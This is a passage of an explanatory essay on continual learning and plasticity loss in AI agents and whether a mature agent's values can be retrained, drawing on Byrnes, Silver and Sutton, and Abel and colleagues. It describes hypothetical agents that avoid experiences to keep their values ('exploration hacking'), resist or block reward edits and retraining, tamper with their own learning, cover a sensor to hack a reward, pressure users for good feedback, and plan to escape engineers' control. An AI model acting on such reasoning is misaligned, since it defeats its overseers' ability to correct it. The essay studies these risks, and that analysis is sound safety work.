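Other evidence is less favourable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey, who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Such narrow changes may also be getting harder to spot. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers may learn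 less from reading what a model writes. The team is therefore working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly.

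## Arguments about retraining the values of a mature agent

No experiment has yet tested an agent that learns for years, plans far ahead and understands that engineers may edit its reward, so what would happen to its values is still debated. Some researchers expect an agent's values to follow its reward for as long as it keeps learning. Others expect a capable agent to avoid or prevent changes to its values. There is also an argument for deliberately stopping values from changing after a certain point. Better remedies for plasticity loss would solve only some of these problems and could make others worse.

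### Whether values keep following reward

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, distinguishes two accounts of how reinforcement learning (RL) shapes people over a lifetime. In "RL with continuous learning", people adopt the thoughts and habits that their innate reward function favours in their current surroundings, and change them when those surroundings change. In "RL learn-then-get-stuck", they pick up patterns in childhood and keep them for life. Byrnes believes that people usually learn continuously and get stuck only in exceptional cases.

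The evidence comes mainly from people. Identical twins who grow up with different families in the same country are about as similar in personality as those who grow up together, and Byrnes infers that upbringing has no measurable lasting effect on personality or values. Similarly, a mouse that has learned to expect cheese after a certain smell will usually unlearn the link soon after the cheese stops coming, a process psychologists call extinction.

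The twin studies are weaker evidence about reward changes than they first appear, because a twin's surroundings change between childhood and adulthood, but on Byrnes's account the innate reward function is there throughout. They therefore suggest that early surroundings stop mattering, which is not quite the same as values changing when the reward is edited. Depression is a closer parallel, because the loss of a reward makes an old desire fade. Byrnes points out that depressed people may find things they used to enjoy unpleasant, and then lose the desire to do them.

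Byrnes grants some exceptions to his account, such as regional accents and childhood phobias that last into adulthood. The simulated ant's collapse suggests that deep networks may be a much larger exception. A reliable remedy for plasticity loss would therefore bring Byrnes's account much closer to being true of artificial agents.

Even a fully plastic agent learns from its surroundings as well as from its reward. A reader of the essay argued that a reward function only starts an agent's education, and that what the agent comes to value depends on which events happen to precede reward in its world. Byrnes agreed that the reward function and the environment both matter, but replied that no training environment could make up for a bad enough reward function. Programmers also can't control the real world, where a mature agent would keep learning.

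### Adjusting the reward as the agent runs

If values do keep following reward, engineers could adjust the reward continually. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton propose something like this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn over long lives from measurable consequences, such as exam results or a user's heart rate, and less from human raters who judge an action before anyone has seen its effects.

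In their sketch, the reward function is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a number. If a user asks the agent to improve their fitness, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback trains the reward network to choose a better combination. An inner loop trains the agent on the current reward, while an outer loop adjusts the reward to suit the user.

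Silver and Sutton argue that people could often correct a bad reward function step by step. In the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, they suggest that signs of human concern could change the AI's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. They add that, as with human goals, nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

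The scheme depends heavily on plasticity. Suppose the correct value of an action drifts by d at every update, and the agent closes a fraction α of the gap each time. The agent's estimate then settles d/α behind the correct value. With d = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the lag is 0.1. If plasticity loss makes the network learn ten times more slowly, the lag grows to 1, which is half the distance between a reward of +1 and a reward of −1. Frequent small adjustments could also cause some plasticity loss, though probably less than sudden large ones.

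Byrnes raises a different objection in his reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He assumes that the agent learns whatever reward it receives, and considers what each possible reward would teach it. An agent rewarded for the user's recorded steps could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could pressure the user into giving good feedback. Suppose the outer loop can choose among rewards that vary along 100 dimensions, but all of them lead to dangerous behaviour in a capable enough agent. Byrnes calls this "a 100-dimensional snake pit", and a clever method of choosing among those rewards would not make the agent safe.

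Another difficulty is that reward corrects the value function only after the agent has carried out a plan. Byrnes points out that this correction comes too late if the plan was to escape the engineers' control or alter the reward function. Earlier warning signs might not help much, because engineers would probably train away the visible misbehaviour and believe they had solved the problem.

Byrnes quotes a podcast in which Silver says that the idea needs an enormous amount of research and that he doesn't claim to have the answers. In the chapter, Silver and Sutton also concede that people have fewer opportunities to step in when agents act on their own for long periods. One way to reduce the danger would be to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes accepts that this might help, but it would give up the long-term planning that makes these agents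 attractive.

Byrnes claims that every available reward is bad, but supports this only with examples and a challenge to propose a better one, so the claim remains unproved. It is much more plausible for an agent that can think of forcing its user to exercise than for a parcel robot. If it is true, better plasticity would not help, because a more plastic agent would just learn the flaws of each new reward sooner.

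### Experience that the agent avoids

Byrnes has never smoked, for fear of becoming addicted. Smoking might well produce a strong reward, which would make him want to smoke again. But he decides whether to try a cigarette based on his present values, and by those values he judges it a bad plan, so he never gets the reward that would create the desire. Byrnes calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "exploration hacking" for something similar, but Byrnes finds that term too negative, because an agent could protect good values this way as well as bad ones.

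This differs from the poor exploration described earlier, in which an agent avoids an action because it has underestimated the reward, and a few random tries can correct the mistake. An agent that avoids an experience on purpose may do so because it has estimated the reward correctly. Offering a larger reward could then backfire, since it would change the agent's values more. To reason like this, the agent needs a world-model that includes its own learning.

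The strategy works only while the agent controls what it learns from. Engineers who keep a replay buffer can recompute the stored rewards and train the value function on them, even if the agent never returns to the recorded situations. They could also add recordings made by other robots. An agent trained with PPO, which has no such buffer, would be harder to retrain this way. If no recordings of the relevant situations exist, the engineers would have to put the agent into them.

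Restoring an agent's plasticity can't supply experience the agent hasn't had. It might even make a capable agent more careful about which experiences it allows itself, just as a person who knows they get addicted easily has more reason to refuse a first cigarette.

### Predictions that block their own correction

A person with a phobia of spiders may meet thousands of harmless ones and stay afraid. In 2021 the blogger Scott Alexander called this kind of problem a "trapped prior", a belief so strong that contrary experience fails to correct it. Byrnes proposes that parts of the brain learn to predict bodily reactions such as alarm, and that the prediction can itself set off the reaction. On this account, if the thought of a spider causes alarm, the brain records that the spider was alarming, and no separate signal marks the alarm as a mistake.

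A small change to the rule for updating values shows how this could happen. Let V be the predicted alarm, and suppose that the true danger is zero. Suppose also that a share k of the alarm the brain records comes from its own prediction, so that the training target is kV instead of 0. The update becomes:

V ← V + α(kV − V) = V − α(1 − k)V

With α = 0.1 and k = 0, the predicted alarm V halves in seven encounters. With k = 0.9, halving takes 69. With k = 1, the error is always zero, so V never changes, however many spiders the person meets. Byrnes says correcting such a fear may take carefully designed exposure therapy.

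The parcel robot couldn't get trapped like this, because its reward code doesn't depend on the robot's predictions. The problem would arise in agents whose reward depends partly on their own thoughts. Byrnes argues that human social instincts work this way, and that brain-like AGI will need rewards like this to care about people. If engineers edited such an agent's reward code, its old predictions might still supply much of the reward.

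More plasticity would have a limited effect. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly halves the number of encounters needed when k is 0.9, but makes no difference when k is 1. Resetting the predictor could work, since it would erase the self-confirming prediction. Engineers might also lower k for a while, so that more of the target came from outside the agent.

### Why an agent might prevent the change

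An agent with long-term goals has a reason to keep them. Byrnes gives the example of someone in the middle of a years-long project to prevent nuclear war. This person would refuse a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave them blissfully content with the world as it is, because the project would fail if they accepted. AI safety researchers call this a case of instrumental convergence because the same reasoning applies to many different goals.

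The argument depends on which values the agent uses to make the comparison. Suppose a much more capable parcel robot cares only about how many parcels it delivers over the next year. It expects to deliver 100,000 if its values stay the same. If the engineers teach it to care about breakages, it will work more slowly and deliver 70,000. After being retrained, it might be happy with 70,000 intact parcels. But it has to choose before it is retrained, using the values it has then, so it would prefer to keep those values and deliver more parcels.

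Byrnes considers this "a very strong default" but not inevitable, because an agent can care about things besides the distant future. Suppose the robot values the engineers' control over it as much as 40,000 deliveries. Accepting the edit is now worth 110,000 and preventing it is worth 100,000, so the robot accepts. People have mixed motives like these. They are wary of brainwashing, yet many of them look back on decades of changes in their own values and feel older and wiser. Byrnes admits that a cynic could call this a rationalization, since people have little choice about getting older.

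A reader of the essay doubted that the human example would apply to far more intelligent agents, arguing that ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also tried to design a motivation system without an incentive to protect its goals, and found this harder than they expected.

The same reader argued that an agent has no reason to preserve some of its preferences. Someone whose shortest route to work goes through a smelly passage will gladly put on a mask, because disliking a smell doesn't involve wanting to keep smelling it. A robot that merely felt uneasy whenever it overruled its engineers might look for a plan that didn't trigger the unease. For the 40,000 in the example to be reliable, the robot would have to value the engineers' control in future situations too, including those it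 could avoid noticing. How to train a robot to value this is an open problem.

Byrnes notes that an agent might want to prevent a change to its values but be unable to. It could try by controlling its own experience or by interfering with its own learning process. Interfering with learning would be far easier for an AI than for a person, because changing code is easier than brain surgery. How well either method worked would depend on what access the engineers gave the agent and how closely they monitored it.

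Restoring plasticity would not remove the robot's incentive to prevent an edit, and might strengthen it. If the robot's network could barely learn, an edit would hardly affect its deliveries, and the robot would gain little by preventing it. The robot would stand to lose 30,000 parcels if its network learned easily. Engineers would do better to make edits before the agent can foresee them, but a mature agent, by definition, already can or soon will.

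### When low plasticity is useful

There are also reasons to want the value function to lose plasticity. In brain-like AGI, as Byrnes describes it, reward keeps updating the agent's desires while its world-model improves. The longer this continues, the more closely the desires fit the reward function, including any mistakes in it.

Byrnes calls the resulting problem over-sculpting. Suppose the robot's edited reward deducts a point whenever a sensor on the belt detects a hard impact. The robot first learns to lower parcels gently. After more training, it finds that it can work faster by covering the sensor and dropping the parcels, so its values shift again. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. If the engineers had stopped updating the robot's values after the first stage, it would have kept lowering parcels gently while its world-model continued to improve.

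Byrnes thinks that stopping all such updates at a fixed time is too crude, because an agent may discover loopholes before it learns what its designers intended. For example, if designers want an agent to avoid misleading people, Byrnes thinks it would first learn to avoid getting caught, because a person's annoyance at catching it is immediate and visible. The agent would then have the wrong value from the start. For the same reason, Byrnes doubts that standard methods against overfitting would help.

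Stopping too early causes what Byrnes calls under-sculpting. The values the agent acquired first become permanent, and these may depend on the order of its training, the quirks of its learning algorithm or the random numbers it started with. Byrnes regards this as the lesser problem, although with over-sculpting engineers can at least study the reward function and work out roughly what the agent will end up wanting.

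The major problem with freezing an agent's value function is that its preferences still change as the concepts behind them change. Suppose the robot's values freeze after it has learned that damage is bad, when the only damage it has seen is crushed boxes. Its world-model later learns about spoiled food, scratched lenses and erased hard drives. Rewards no longer correct the robot's values, so whether it treats these as bad depends on how its concept of damage happens to grow.

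Byrnes suspects that people underestimate the difficulty with a broader concept such as human flourishing. People judge whether some strange future would count as flourishing by imagining it and consulting their own reactions, which come from human social instincts. The concept seems to extend easily because they keep checking it against those reactions. An agent without such instincts would have nothing equivalent to check against.

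Several readers objected that language models already judge unfamiliar moral cases well, even though they lack human instincts. Byrnes replied that today's models behave acceptably because they learn by imitating people, and that later systems will probably rely much more on reinforcement learning. Byrnes conceded that the argument about human reactions might be partly wrong and needed more thought.

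Seen this way, loss of plasticity is a form of unplanned early stopping. It could protect an agent's values from flaws in its reward function, but engineers don't choose when it sets in or which values it fixes. It can also affect the world-model, which Byrnes thinks has to keep learning if the agent is to be useful. Running a remedy all the time would restore learning throughout the agent, but it would also restore the pressure toward reward hacking.

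A better arrangement might be to allow updates only in certain circumstances, which is how Byrnes suggests human compassion works. In this hypothesis, the brain has a learned detector for other people that updates only when the senses indicate that a person is present. At other times its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to the thought of a person. People therefore don't unlearn compassion for friends who are far away, even though mistreating an absent friend might bring no immediate penalty.

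Engineers could try something similar by keeping a value function nearly fixed, then restoring its plasticity for a limited period after an edit they had checked. Plasticity injection or a partial reset might let them choose when the network learns. But they would still have to decide how long to leave learning on. If the period were too short, the old values would remain, and if it were too long, the agent would have time to find the loopholes in the new reward. Byrnes describes this choice as "pick your poison" and offers no solution.

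### Plasticity and the agent's own influence

A more general argument suggests that plasticity may have a cost for any agent. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. Empowerment, an older concept, is the influence of its actions on what it observes. Both are measured in bits of information. For an agent that acts first at each of n steps, with actions A₁ to Aₙ and observations O₁ to Oₙ, the two quantities are:

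plasticity = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

empowerment = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term in the first sum measures how much the observations so far help predict the next action, given the earlier actions. The second sum does the same with the roles exchanged. Because agent and environment are symmetric in this respect, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. In a two-player poker game, for example, Alice's influence over Bob equals Bob's susceptibility to Alice.

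The two sums add up to the total information that the actions and observations share, which is limited. Suppose a robot has two possible actions and sees a light that is either red or green. Over ten steps, its actions can carry at most ten bits. If the robot acts at random and the light shows each action, its empowerment is ten bits and its plasticity is zero. If the light is random and each action copies the last colour, the robot's plasticity is nine bits, because no action follows the tenth light, and its empowerment is zero. Abel and colleagues prove that the limit is tight, so an agent can't maximize both at once.

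They illustrate the cases in between with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but not control it. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it. From each room to the next, the mouse gains a little more control over the light and has a little less to learn from it.

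The theorem concerns an agent's actions rather than its values, so it does not show that an agent must resist new values to have power over its surroundings. If the parcel robot stops at red lights and moves at green ones, it has positive plasticity by this definition, even when the engineers have switched off learning and no reward could change its values. Abel and colleagues suggest a variant that measures how much observations influence an agent's internal state, which would be more relevant to whether its values can change.

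Oddly, the definition also assigns zero plasticity to every agent in a deterministic environment, because no observation could have turned out differently. If it were certain from the beginning that the reward would change at step 1,000, and the rest of the robot's world were equally predictable, the robot could revise all its values in response and still have zero plasticity.

The limit holds for every agent, whatever its network, so no remedy for plasticity loss could remove it. But it applies only to a single pair of time periods, so an agent could learn from its surroundings for a while and influence them afterwards. The limit also doesn't prevent a reward edit from changing an agent's values. Over 10,000 steps, the robot with two actions could exchange up to 10,000 bits with its environment, and it needs only one bit to find out whether drops now score +1 or −1. The theorem also doesn't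 imply that an agent will want to influence its surroundings at all.

### Agents that keep learning after release

Most work on aligning AI systems has assumed that developers finish training a model, test it and release it. In the 2025 keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan warned that many methods of alignment and evaluation depend on a single static model, so they don't suit one that keeps changing. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* also treats the ability to learn without limit or supervision as a danger separate from the problem of writing a good reward function.

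*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) applies this concern to language model agents that learn on the job. Developers can currently do safety training last, so that no later training undoes it. An agent that keeps learning after release would get much of its training at work, where the goal is to do the job well. The essay compares this to people who are rewarded for billable hours and become less honest about how they spend their time. An edit to the agent's reward could work at first and then wear off as months of experience at work changed its values again.

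Values could also change without any new reward. The essay uses Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as examples of a simpler and broader one. For example, a person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and become a utilitarian, who cares chiefly about maximising welfare. The essay argues that agents will often have to reflect on their goals, for instance when two conflict, and that an agent with lasting memory would keep its conclusions. If several copies share a memory, one copy's new values might spread to the others.

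For the parcel robot, this could weaken the link between a reward and the value it was meant to change. Suppose the robot reflected on its training and concluded that protecting property in general was what mattered. A later change to the reward that penalised only rough handling of parcels might then affect how the robot applies this value to parcels without changing the value itself, even if the network had no trouble learning the new penalty.

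The essay recommends limiting how far an agent can drift from the version its developers tested, and prefers that the agent store what it learns as readable text. Both measures deliberately restrict plasticity. They may also prevent the agent from doing some hard research tasks, which might need unlimited changes to the network's weights. The essay quotes Byrnes's view that language models could never invent whole new fields through text alone. If that is right, developers who want agents that can invent new fields will be under pressure to remove the limits.

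Continual learning could also make corrections easier. When an agent did something wrong in a new situation, developers could quickly retrain it, and the correction might last longer than one made by adding an instruction to its prompt, as they do now. They might also give it a little character training every day before it went back to work. But according to the essay, methods that let an agent keep learning new skills may not work equally well for alignment. If a robot learned the layout of a new warehouse in an afternoon, that would show that its world-model is plastic, but its engineers would still have to test whether its value function is plastic too.
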